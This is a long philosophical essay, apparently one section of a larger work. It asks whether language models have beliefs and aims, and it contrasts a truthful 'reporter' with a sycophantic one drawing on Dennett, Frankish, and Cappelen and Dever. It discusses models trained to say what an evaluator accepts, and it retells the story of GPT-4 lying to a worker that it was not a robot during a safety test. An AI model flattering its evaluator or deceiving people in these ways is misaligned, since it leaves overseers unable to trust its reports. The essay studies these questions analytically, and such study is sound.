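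A chatbot that flatters only some of the time could be in Ella's position. Suppose the evaluator gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the chatbot gives the true answer to 50 of those, the evaluator's answer to the other 50, and the true answer to the remaining 900. "It aims at truth" correctly predicts 950 answers, and so does "it aims at approval". Listing the chatbot's answers one by one takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already knows the truth and the evaluator's opinions needs only about 500 bits under either interpretation, to list the 50 exceptions at ten bits each. Both patterns are real by Dennett's definition, and if the exceptions are random, he would say that no fact determines which aim the chatbot has. But if the chatbot follows the evaluator on politics and the truth on everything else, a description that says so predicts every answer and is better than either interpretation.

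### Was Dennett a behaviorist?

Chalmers groups Dennett with the interpreters who work from behavior. Yet Dennett criticized behaviorism in "Skinner Skinned", an essay on the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition* applies Dennett's ideas to chatbots and concludes that their behavior is "all there is to evaluate". A reader who commented on it cites "Skinner Skinned" and says Dennett thought that explanations of goals and beliefs would have to mention internal states.

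Both descriptions of Dennett can be right, because explaining behavior differs from saying what makes it true that someone has a belief. Dennett accepted explanations that cite beliefs. For example, he observed that a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passersby will come to believe that lunch is free. He also thought that when we attribute beliefs we indirectly measure "a reality diffused in the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)".

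But Dennett denied that each belief must correspond to a separate structure in the brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, and took beliefs to be something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replied with a second set of printed frames. The earlier program had started with sharp bars and added noise, while the new one started with blurred bars and repeatedly sharpened them. The results looked much alike. Dennett said it could be rational to ignore the difference and describe a frame simply as bars, even with good evidence about which process had produced it.

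If belief works the same way, two systems with the same dispositions have the same beliefs, even if they work differently inside. On this view, the brain matters because it produces the dispositions. Chalmers's grouping is therefore fair as an account of what determines belief for Dennett, though Dennett was not a behaviorist about how to explain what people do.

### What Dennett thought that machines believe

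Dennett gave a direct answer about machine belief during an experiment on imitation. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the resulting model, which they called DigiDan. For each question, they collected four DigiDan answers of roughly the same length as Dennett's, without selecting for quality. Participants saw all five answers and guessed which was Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

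The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%. Another 98 people, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, tried to pick out the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and scored 24%, which was not reliably better than chance. The researchers found only 21 strings of six or more words that DigiDan's answers shared with the training texts, and most were stock phrases, so DigiDan was not simply copying.

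One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a chess machine differs from a person in this respect. Dennett answered that we have already built "digital boxes of truths", but that these are not autonomous agents and "don't have beliefs because they aren't able to act on them". Only five experts picked this answer, while eleven picked a DigiDan answer according to which some existing robots already have beliefs and desires.

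Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, defends the experts. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was perhaps best known for a theory under which chess machines do have beliefs, so DigiDan's answer arguably fitted his writings better than Dennett's own answer did. In July 2022 Dennett told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still held that chess computers are "very limited" agents. He wrote that we can predict their moves by attributing to them beliefs about the pieces and a desire for checkmate.

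Dennett's original answer was that a system must be able to act to have beliefs. Schwitzgebel suggests that the late Dennett may have required at least "Popperian" reasoning, Dennett's term for testing possible actions in thought before trying them. Under that requirement, if a chatbot that only answers questions cannot reason this way, the two reporters do not differ in belief, because neither has any beliefs. But if choosing a chess move is enough to make a machine a limited agent, choosing an answer might be enough too. Dennett's two statements therefore leave it unclear whether a question-answering system can have beliefs.

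DigiDan produced the kind of thing that Dennett might say, while Dennett answered the questions sincerely. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that DigiDan has no opinions about consciousness or God. They also stressed that participants could not reply to the answers or ask their own questions, and they assumed that experts would have identified the model in a proper conversation. On Dennett's theory, the fact that DigiDan matched him on ten short answers is no reason to credit it with his beliefs, since a longer exchange could have revealed a different pattern.

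### Counterfeit people

A year later, Dennett (2023) argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that companies using AI to create fake people should be liable for it. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes his demand that we outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He also wanted a kind of watermark that would make phones and computers warn their users about fakes.

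Dennett worried about what imitation does to human trust. In a 2023 interview with his university's publication Tufts Now, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he said he had not foreseen how good language models would become. He thought the most pressing danger was a world in which nobody knows whom to believe.

He said much less there about what the models believe. But he retold a story in which GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, "apparently figured out" that it was in a safety test and lied to a person, saying it was visually impaired. Someone who lies says something they don't believe, so Dennett was describing the model from the intentional stance, although a story told in an interview is weak evidence of his considered view.

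Several readers at Daily Nous objected that Dennett was not entitled to use the word "counterfeit". For decades he had held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as having them is useful for prediction. Chatbots seem to meet this standard at least partly. One reader asked what Dennett would say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real.

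In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) replies in Dennett's defense that he wrote about counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems, and never equated the two. Schliesser draws the distinction from Dennett's early work, in which every person is an intentional system but an intentional system need not be a person. Schliesser takes personhood to be a moral or legal status. A chess computer can therefore have beliefs, in Dennett's sense, without being a person. This answers the objection, but Dennett had invited it by writing, in a passage Schliesser quotes, that we naturally "treat anything that seems to talk sensibly with us as a person", and by calling this adopting the intentional stance.

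A failed prediction can also reveal a counterfeit person. A reader of Schliesser's post imagines someone who takes a chatbot on a dating site for a human being and arranges to meet it in town. A person with the beliefs and desires the chatbot has expressed would probably turn up. The chatbot never will, so the pattern that made it look like a person does not extend beyond the conversation.

A sycophantic reporter need not be counterfeit in this way, since it might tell everyone that it is a machine. It can also be as much of an intentional system as the truthful reporter, with accurate beliefs about its evaluator and an aim that those beliefs help it achieve. Dennett's watermark would appear on both reporters' answers, so to tell them apart we need to know which beliefs and aims we attribute to a chatbot when we take the intentional stance.

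### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish applied Dennett's principles to ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that Balzac was in Rome that day and said the bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish described a woman who wanted to visit the town where Balzac had married, it named Berdychiv as her destination. Frankish argues that we could roughly predict these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Attributing millions of other beliefs to it would be just as useful for predicting its answers to other questions. The method has limits, since the model put the wedding in Paris on another trial.

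A chatbot's desires are harder to identify. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing, advising or comforting anyone. He therefore attributes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a contribution should be suitably informative, truthful or well evidenced, relevant and clear.

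On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that Balzac married there and that this was relevant. It was not trying to tell Frankish anything, just as a chess computer moves its queen without hoping to impress its opponent. Frankish cites Dennett's memoir, *I've Been Thinking* (2023), to show that Dennett approved of this approach. That approval is hard to reconcile with Dennett's earlier statement that smart machines have no beliefs.

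If Frankish is right, neither reporter wants to inform its evaluator or to please him. But they could still be playing different games, one in which a good move is a true answer and another in which it is an answer the evaluator will accept. Frankish does not draw this distinction. He says that fine-tuning on human feedback improves a model's performance at the chat game, which is correct as long as raters reward replies that meet Grice's standards. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the same training teaches the model a game in which truth matters less. An interpreter could look for the difference by falsely insisting to the chatbot that Balzac married in Paris and seeing whether it agrees.

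Frankish asks why we shouldn't say that humans, too, are only playing the chat game. He replies that perhaps we should if we knew only their words. We attribute more desires to people because their words fit with so much else they do. By the same reasoning, a language model that also ran software or spent money would give an interpreter more behavior to explain. If it went out of its way to win favorable ratings, for example, a desire for approval might be part of the best explanation of its behavior.

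### Reporters that would answer differently

Suppose the two reporters have agreed on every input anyone has tested. Dennett described each of his printed frames as a window on a much larger world of data, and we can think of a set of test questions the same way. The truthful and sycophantic interpretations describe the tested answers equally well, but they predict different answers to questions the evaluator gets wrong. Since a pattern can be real before anyone has found it, Dennett can say that the reporters already differ in what guides their answers.

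Now suppose that nobody will ever ask a question on which the evaluator is wrong. If the pattern has to cover only what a system actually does, the two reporters show the same pattern and so have the same beliefs and aims. But Frankish treats Dennett's theory as a theory of dispositions, on which a believer is ready to respond appropriately in a wide range of situations, including some that never arise. Dennett's remark about the dispositions of the brain and body supports this reading. The reporters would then differ because they would answer such a question differently if someone asked it.

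An investigator could find this out without asking these questions, by studying how each reporter works. Dennett held that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance, although the more accurate predictions usually take more effort than is practical. If an engineer traces a reporter's calculations and finds that it would repeat the evaluator's mistakes, that finding overrides an interpretation on which it aims at truth. Dennett can therefore accept mechanistic evidence about belief, because the mechanism shows how the system would behave, and for him those dispositions determine what it believes.

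### Reporters that never answer differently

In a footnote, Dennett discussed a case close to full equivalence. Two people agree exactly about how an artifact will behave, but they interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Both think the artifact sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett said that the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

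Frankish reaches a similar conclusion about Balzac's wedding. We could say ChatGPT believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that it believes the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is useful for making good moves in the game. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies. If they do, he regards them as two notations for the same facts. By the same reasoning, "it aims at truth" and "it aims at acceptance" would be two notations for one pattern whenever they predict the same answer to every possible input.

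Dennett's principles may still favor one notation, depending on how the agreement comes about. Suppose a reporter says "Canberra" to an evaluator who has just insisted on Sydney. We can interpret the reporter as a sycophant only if we attribute to it an odd belief about the evaluator. But from the intentional stance, we attribute the beliefs a system ought to have given what it has perceived, and this reporter ought to expect the evaluator to object. We should therefore interpret it as truthful, along with any other reporter that gives the same answers, whatever process produces them.

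If the evaluator is perfectly informed, however, it accepts an answer exactly when the answer is true. Dennett's warning about the thermostat then applies. If a system never has to distinguish truth from acceptance, we have no reason to attribute to it an aim as specific as truth or acceptance. We could say only that it tries to give the right answer, without specifying what makes an answer right.

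The design stance can reveal a difference even here. Suppose both reporters start from the same estimate of what is true. The truthful reporter states it directly, while the sycophantic one passes it to another component, which works out what a perfectly informed evaluator would conclude. If an engineer disables that component, the sycophantic reporter stops giving sensible answers and the truthful one keeps answering as before. Disabling a component is not an input, so the reporters can differ in this way even if they agree on every possible input. Someone could predict this result from the reporters' designs, but not from only the beliefs and aims that explain their answers.

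Dennett would probably compare the two reporters to his two printing processes, and say that the reporters produce the same pattern of belief by different means. A developer might still care which design a reporter has, because damage or further training could affect the two designs differently and make their answers diverge.

Another option is to take the intentional stance toward the component itself. A commenter at Daily Nous points out that Dennett also applied his theory of content to systems within the brain. We might say that the extra component represents the evaluator's opinion, because this helps us predict what happens when an engineer tampers with it. The two reporters would then contain parts with different contents. But a part can represent something that the whole system has no belief about. For example, part of a person's visual system may track the edges of shapes even if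 the person has never thought about edges. To conclude that the reporters themselves have different beliefs or aims, we would need a theory that ties a whole system's attitudes to its internal states. Lewis's later account does this, but Dennett's does not.

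## What does Cappelen and Dever's argument from observed behavior imply for the two reporters?

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from what people notice when they talk to ChatGPT, and conclude that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows, believes and wants things. They think it is a mistake to study a language model by starting with a theory of belief, as Dennett did, and asking which systems it fits. Most participants in the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time, but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing minds to language models, names Cappelen and Dever as an exception.

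### From an answer to a goal

Cappelen and Dever's argument has two premises. According to the Observation Premise, ChatGPT and similar models understand and answer our questions. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us Paris. It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes.

The Holistic Network Premise connects these abilities to others:

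- A system that understands questions in English knows what the words mean and how they combine.
- A system that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows something about that topic.
- A system that knows something also believes it.
- Answering is a speech act, so a system that answers is acting.
- A system that acts has intentions, and intentions bring goals with them.
- A system that picks actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

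These links are strong, but contrary evidence can override them. Cappelen and Dever imagine a skeptic, Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They reply that school tests make sense only because correct answers indicate knowledge. If Claude has no knowledge of geography, its long run of correct answers looks like a fluke.

A sycophantic reporter's success would not be a fluke, however, because it can predict what its evaluator thinks and the evaluator knows the subject. In the earlier case, the evaluator is right about 900 of 1,000 questions. Both reporters reliably answer those 900 correctly, so the argument credits both with knowing the answers and believing them. On the other 100, the sycophant's answers are false, so it has no knowledge from which we could infer belief.

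The argument also doesn't settle what the sycophant's goal is. According to the argument, anything that answers a question has some intention in doing so, but that intention could be to say what is true or to say what the evaluator will accept.

### Trusting what people notice

Cappelen and Dever argue that a user's impression counts as evidence because people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without. They would put our reliability well above 99%. At 99%, we would take one refrigerator in a hundred to have a mind, and hardly anyone does. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which produced canned replies from simple rules, fooled some people, but not for long.

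Cappelen and Dever also argue that we rarely need a theory of something before we can recognize it. Biologists identified frogs long before anyone knew about genes. We can learn whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about the rules of every human language. Millière and Buckner trace the dispute over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Cappelen and Dever treat such disagreements as a reason not to wait for a theory before answering.

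Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that we may be good only at recognizing people, who happen to have minds. If so, that skill could fail when we meet something that talks like a person but isn't one. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies.

Even if that reply succeeds, someone who can tell a person from a refrigerator may not be able to tell an honest speaker from a flatterer, because the speaker and the flatterer may both have minds, and a good flatterer seems honest. *Going Whole Hog* observes that if ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and a user points out that Gareth Evans did, ChatGPT thanks the user and corrects itself. A truthful model and a sycophantic one would both do this. An observer could tell them apart only by seeing how they respond to a false correction.

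### Evidence of belief, not what belief is

Some readers took the argument for a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the causal role it plays. Cappelen and Dever reply that theirs is "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". Linguistic behavior is strong evidence of mental states, but having a mental state doesn't consist in producing that behavior.

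They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. We conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that an innocent man could be standing there with a knife shouldn't make us less confident. They treat thought experiments about mindless talkers the same way. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. At most, the example shows that sensible replies can mislead us, which we already knew.

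This separates Cappelen and Dever from the interpretationists. Davidson held that an interpreter could learn everything about a speaker's beliefs. Cappelen and Dever don't say whether the links between mental states are part of what those states are or only reliable connections. They even accept that creatures could function exactly as we do but have no mental states.

Cappelen and Dever also distinguish their view from Dennett's, which they call antirealist. Dennett would probably have rejected that label, since he called himself a mild realist. But he held that a system is a believer because we can predict it well by treating it as one. Cappelen and Dever reverse the explanation and hold that treating a system as a believer works because it is one.

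The two reporters could therefore give the same answers and still differ in belief or aim. A user who credits both with a concern for truth would be wrong about one of them, just as we would be wrong about Jones if he were innocent.

### Meaning from outside

Cappelen and Dever are externalists about what words mean. In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they used externalism to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts. They argued that existing externalist theories relied too heavily on features of human beings and needed adapting.

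One of their examples is SmartCredit, a program trained to match human assessors' credit scores. Suppose it prints "Lucie is high risk". The English words alone do not show that the program means what an English speaker would mean by them. An externalist looks at how the program came to produce the output, but given that history, the output could be about either Lucie's chance of repaying a loan or the score an assessor would give her. The same ambiguity arises between a truthful and a sycophantic reporter.

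Cappelen and Dever give a simpler explanation of how ChatGPT's words refer. People wrote its training text about real things, so the text puts the model in causal contact with those things. We can talk about Plato, who died long ago, or about mountains we have never visited, because we got the words from other people. A speaker can even refer to the logician Gödel while being wrong about everything Gödel did. ChatGPT's "Paris" refers to Paris in much the same way.

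Their order of argument has changed, though. According to Nikhil Mahant's review, their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as human ones, then asks how they could. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever say we already know that ChatGPT can talk about Paris. They argue that a theory of meaning has to explain this, and that externalism gains support because it can explain it. Cappelen's *Philosophy of AI* page lists another paper of theirs, "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs", as forthcoming in the collection *Communicating with AI*.

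Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) attack the idea directly in the same collection. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They reject the externalist reply that a model can borrow meanings by deferring to human speakers. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, describes two ways to resist this kind of conclusion. Models might have the required intentions, or a word might refer even if its user has no attitude of deference.

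*Going Whole Hog* contains a general reply to such objections. If meaningful speech requires intentions, and ChatGPT plainly tells us things, then ChatGPT has the required intentions. Cappelen and Dever often use this argument, and it is logically valid. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the same conditional and argue that because ChatGPT lacks the intentions, its output is not meaningful speech. Which argument we should accept depends on whether we are surer that ChatGPT tells us things or that it has no intentions.

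Externalism mostly removes one difference between the reporters described earlier, namely that one uses "The diamond is in the room" to mean "You would accept that the diamond is in the room". If both reporters learned English from the same text, "diamond" refers to diamonds for both. Later training against an evaluator might shift the meaning, as the SmartCredit example suggests. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that it may sometimes stop being obvious what an AI means, and that we might then have to rely on a disputed theory of meaning. Two reporters that give the same answers for different reasons could be such a case.

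### Believing what it is disposed to say

Cappelen and Dever offer what they call a toy model of one way a text predictor might come to believe something. In this model, training disposes ChatGPT to say certain things, and it believes them because it is disposed to say them. It doesn't need to have believed them beforehand. Cappelen and Dever compare this to a remark attributed to the novelist E. M. Forster, that he knows what he thinks when he sees what he says.

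On this account, the disposition is also the system's evidence. ChatGPT knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, but it can't have learned this by being told it in the training text, because a network that doesn't yet understand English can't be told anything in English. It also knows things that the text never stated, and rejects things that the text did state. Cappelen and Dever suggest an analogy with our sense of grammar. Long exposure to a language leaves us with a feeling that some strings of words are well formed, and we rightly treat that feeling as evidence. The model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way might likewise be its evidence about the world.

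In the toy model, a sycophantic reporter whose evaluator thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia believes it too, because the reporter is disposed to say "Sydney". It is then sincerely mistaken, rather than knowingly saying something false to please the evaluator. The truthful reporter is disposed to say "Canberra", so it believes that Canberra is the capital. The two differ in belief even if nobody ever asks them the question, because each already has its disposition. But if they would give the same answer to every possible input, they have the same dispositions to speak, and the toy model assigns them the same beliefs.

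The toy model makes it too hard for a system to count as lying. *Going Whole Hog* includes, among its everyday descriptions of chatbots, the story of GPT-4 and the worker it asked to solve a visual puzzle, which Dennett also retold. GPT-4 wrote to itself that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and then told the worker that it was not one. It was disposed to say both things, so the toy model gives no reason to count only the private remark as its belief. The same problem arises for a chatbot instructed to lose a quiz, which will say "Sydney" because it has been asked for wrong answers.

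The obvious repair is to count only what a system is disposed to say when it is trying to tell the truth. A sycophant could then say "Sydney" to win approval without believing it. But to apply the repaired model, we would need to know the system's aim before we could determine its beliefs. The model is explicitly a rough account of only one route to belief, so this problem doesn't refute the larger argument. It does show that we can't settle whether a reporter is sincere using only an account of belief based on dispositions to speak.

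Murray Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about our world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply with a conversation about a bag containing 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT puts the chance that a randomly drawn marble is red at 99.9%, and lowers it to zero when the user adds that the marble is small. Cappelen and Dever count being told something as a way of encountering new facts. That seems right, but it doesn't distinguish updating on what a user says from agreeing with the user, since both produce the same reply in the marble case.

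### Does training make truth the aim?

Some critics say ChatGPT has no concept of truth and is a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Cappelen and Dever first point out that many philosophers think having the concept takes very little. It may be enough to recognize that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which ChatGPT can do.

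Cappelen and Dever also quote ChatGPT's statement that it always aims to give truthful answers. This doesn't help much in comparing the reporters. An evaluator would like to hear it, so the sycophantic reporter would make the same statement.

Their more substantial argument is about how a thing acquires an aim. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because evolution selected hearts that did so, and a juicer has the aim of extracting juice because a designer intended it to. ChatGPT has no ancestors, and nobody chose its billions of weights one by one, so neither account fits it well. But training resembles selection, because it tries out settings of the weights, keeps the ones that score well and changes the ones that score badly. Cappelen and Dever think that such a history can also give a system aims.

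Cappelen and Dever argue that the aim should be truth because of the text the model was trained on. Millions of people wrote that text, and they assume for the sake of argument that most of those people were trying to say true things. The writers' intentions produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a model that says largely true things. Children come to care about truth in a similar way, by growing up around people who do.

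But the comparison with evolution can support a different conclusion. We say the heart is for pumping blood, not for making a thumping sound, because pumping helped animals survive. Pretraining selects for fit to the text, mistakes included, so it favors truth only as far as the text is true. Cappelen and Dever would have to say that the writers' aim passes to the model anyway, which goes beyond the analogy with the heart.

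A model's history also includes training on human ratings. Cappelen and Dever say that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, presumably gave ChatGPT its goal of helpfully answering users. If rewards can do that, rewarding a model for agreeing with its raters can give it the goal of agreement, even if the raters were always right.

Cappelen and Dever quote Emma Borg, who argues that the norm for a language model's output is plausibility rather than truth. They reply that humans are also biased and inconsistent, yet still aim at truth. This is a fair reply to an objection based only on the number of errors, but the pattern of a system's errors can also be evidence of its aim. If a model's false answers match the evaluator's opinion across many subjects, a desire to be accepted explains them better than ordinary fallibility does.

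*Going Whole Hog* contains an explanation of this kind. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, an older version of ChatGPT said a man had walked across the seabed at low tide in about five hours. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its urge to do as it was asked may have been so strong that it gave an answer when no true one existed. They offer this explanation to defend ChatGPT's rationality, but it implies that the urge to comply outweighed the aim of telling the truth.

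### The grammar module

Cappelen and Dever argue that finding a representation through mechanistic interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a mental state. Their argument applies to attempts to learn why a reporter gives an answer by looking inside it.

To show that it isn't necessary, they discuss what it means for a speaker to follow the rules of grammar. Linguists describe these rules in terms of hidden structures that ordinary speakers don't notice. A "Chomsky module" in the brain, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, might apply the rules whenever we build a sentence. Or we might usually build sentences with shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping a few words. The module would then check the results later, when we aren't speaking, and correct any shortcut that breaks the rules. In that case, a scientist who scanned the brain while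 someone was speaking would see only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever hold that the speaker is still following the rules, because the module used them to train the shortcuts and they remain the standard for judging what she says.

Cappelen and Dever then move the module that corrects the speaker outside her head. The correction could come from a consulting linguist or from the habits of her whole community. No scan of her brain would then find the rules, yet she would still be following them. Similarly, a language model might reason by rules of logic that no probe can find in it.

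The example shows that a search can fail because it looks in the wrong place or at the wrong time. It is less clear whether the example shows anything about how the speaker produced a particular sentence. Suppose a child has memorized that 7 × 8 = 56, and a teacher corrected her whenever she got it wrong. The rules of multiplication determine whether her answer is right, but she answers from memory, without multiplying. Cappelen and Dever accept this distinction elsewhere. They ask how many outcomes a race between four people can have if exactly two of them tie. There are six possible pairs, and six orders in which the pair and the other two runners can finish, so the answer is 36. They say a system could have memorized this answer without any reasoning. Knowing what happened inside the system would help us find out whether it reasoned on a given occasion.

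An evaluator who corrects a reporter during training plays the same part as the consulting linguist. If we accept the example, the reporter might therefore be following the evaluator's standard even though nothing inside it represents the evaluator. So an engineer who finds no model of the evaluator's opinions in a reporter would not have shown that the reporter is truthful.

### The dog-snout detector

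The other example is meant to show that finding a representation is not sufficient. Researchers take a network that identifies animals in pictures and look for the image that makes one of its neurons most active. The image they find looks to them like a dog's snout, so they conclude that the neuron detects snouts and that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts.

Cappelen and Dever object to the labeling. The image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers called it a snout. For the label to describe how the network works, something about the network has to make the neuron's activity about snouts. In their example, if a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, nobody would conclude that you were thinking about Argentina.

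The obvious reply is that researchers can intervene on the neuron as well as look at a picture. They can switch it off to see whether the network stops recognizing dogs whose snouts are visible, and activate it artificially to see whether the network starts finding dogs where there are none. If both happen, the network uses the neuron as a sign of dogs, which isn't true of the Argentina-shaped pattern.

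An intervention can't fully determine the content, though. Perhaps the neuron responds to any dark patch below two dark circles, and in the training pictures only dogs' snouts looked like that. Researchers would have to try pictures with only the pattern or only a dog's snout, such as a panda's face or a dog seen from the side. Even then, they need a theory of why a state with this causal role represents one thing and not another, which is the old problem of the frog's flies and bees.

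Cappelen and Dever leave room for this kind of work, because they claim only that a labeled neuron proves nothing by itself. They say that resemblance, a creator's intention or reliable causation might give a state its content, and that interpretability findings combined with philosophical argument might support conclusions about thought. They also draw on such findings themselves. When OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled the neurons of an earlier model, GPT-2 XL, one neuron seemed to be associated with "truth, skin, or sun", which they take as a possible sign that models have concepts that people lack.

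But a line of printed text isn't evidence by itself either, because it is only a pattern of pixels until somebody reads it as an answer. Cappelen and Dever let users read ChatGPT's words without a theory of meaning, but ask interpretability researchers to supply one. They can defend this difference by saying that people have a lifetime of practice at understanding speakers and none at understanding neurons. That is a good reason to start with conversation, but it gives less support for ignoring a system's internals when two hypotheses predict the same conversation. Interventions of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein use to test for belief are most useful in those cases.

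### Clever Hans and Clever Mathematician

*Going Whole Hog* also describes an invented character, Clever Mathematician, who is very like a sycophantic reporter. He is a more capable version of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was watching its trainer, whose posture changed slightly when the horse reached the right number. Clever Mathematician proves theorems by watching an audience of mathematicians. He makes a few chalk marks, sees their eyes light up as he begins to draw a tangent, and continues the line. He proves smaller results this way and then uses them to prove larger ones.

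Cappelen and Dever deny that Clever Hans can add, but they say that Clever Mathematician is at some point simply a mathematician. The horse responds to one crude signal and can do only one trick, while the man responds to fine details and can produce any proof that his audience would recognize. They think that tracking an audience can be a way of doing mathematics, and that many of our own abilities rely on other people in the same way.

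A sycophantic reporter that tracks a knowledgeable evaluator across every subject looks much more like the man than the horse. We could then describe both reporters as aiming at truth and differing only in method, with the sycophantic one using the evaluator as someone might use a thermometer to find out the temperature.

Another part of *Going Whole Hog* makes this description harder to rule out. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a face that bulges outward, because human vision developed among faces that do. Cappelen and Dever say that our vision isn't malfunctioning here, since the conditions are abnormal. They suggest that a language model's training might determine which conditions are normal for it. If the evaluator was right throughout a reporter's training, then a mistaken evaluator is an abnormal condition. The reporter's false answers could then be illusions of this sort rather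 than evidence that it wants approval.

We can test this excuse by telling the reporter that the evaluator is mistaken. Just as a person stops relying on a thermometer they learn is broken, a reporter that aims at truth should stop following the evaluator once it has good reason to think him wrong, if it has other information to use, whereas a reporter that aims at acceptance should keep following him. In the SmartVault, the reporter can read the predictor's calculations, so it already has better information about the diamond than the evaluator does. If it still repeats the evaluator's mistake, a lack of better information can't be the excuse.

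### What could count as a defeater?

If behavior is evidence, identical behavior is identical evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes this exact:

new odds of truthful to sycophantic = old odds × P(answers if truthful) ÷ P(answers if sycophantic)

When both hypotheses predict the same answers equally well, those answers don't change the odds between them. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 in favor of the truthful interpretation is still at 4 to 1 after 900 matching answers. A single answer on which the reporters differ can change the odds a great deal. Suppose that a truthful reporter would say "Sydney" 2% of the time and a sycophantic one 95% of the time. After hearing "Sydney", the odds in favor of the truthful interpretation fall from 4 to 4 × 0.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.08, which is about 12 to 1 in favor of sycophancy.

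Cappelen and Dever argue that a skeptic can override what we observe only by naming a specific feature, showing that nothing could have the mental state in question without it, and showing that language models lack it. They add that no condition may be so strict that ordinary people fail it. Sycophancy would therefore not count against a model's having a mind, because people who flatter their employers still have beliefs and goals. But an investigator who suspects sycophancy only needs a reason to think that the reporter has a goal other than truth, not proof that it has no mind. The Observation Premise doesn't make the assumption that the reporter's goal is truth especially hard to challenge.

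Training history could supply such a reason, and Cappelen and Dever can't easily exclude it, since they use history to explain why ChatGPT aims at truth. Records showing that raters repeatedly rewarded false answers they agreed with would weaken the case for a truthful aim. The records are much less informative if the raters were always right, because Friedl and colleagues proved that the same training can then produce either reporter. The history of the weights might still reveal which one we have, because it shows which calculations the rewards strengthened in each system, but an investigator who relies on it is studying the mechanism.

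A mechanism can count as a defeater without proving what a system thinks. We can stop crediting Clever Hans with arithmetic once we learn that he gets the answer wrong when his trainer doesn't know it, even if we have no theory of how horses represent things. An engineer might similarly find that a reporter's answers depend on a component that predicts the evaluator's opinion. Clever Mathematician shows that this wouldn't settle the matter, but the finding would still make approval a serious rival to truth as an explanation of the answers.

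The hardest case is a pair of reporters that agree on every possible input. No conversation could tell them apart, but Cappelen and Dever can still allow that they differ, because they don't think behavior constitutes belief. In a footnote, they accept that there might be creatures whose knowledge we could discover only with brain scans and philosophical analysis, but they see no good reason to think we will ever meet one. Yet a developer who has tested a reporter only on questions that its evaluator can answer is already in a similar position, at least until someone asks a question that the evaluator gets wrong.

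## Are language models consistent enough to interpret, and what is being interpreted?

An interpretation attributes one set of beliefs and aims to one subject. A chatbot's answers may vary too much for an interpreter to predict them from any set of beliefs. It may also be unclear which subject has the beliefs, because one trained model holds many conversations at once and can play many characters.

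### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with a view that doesn't attribute beliefs to language models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors compare the models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism.

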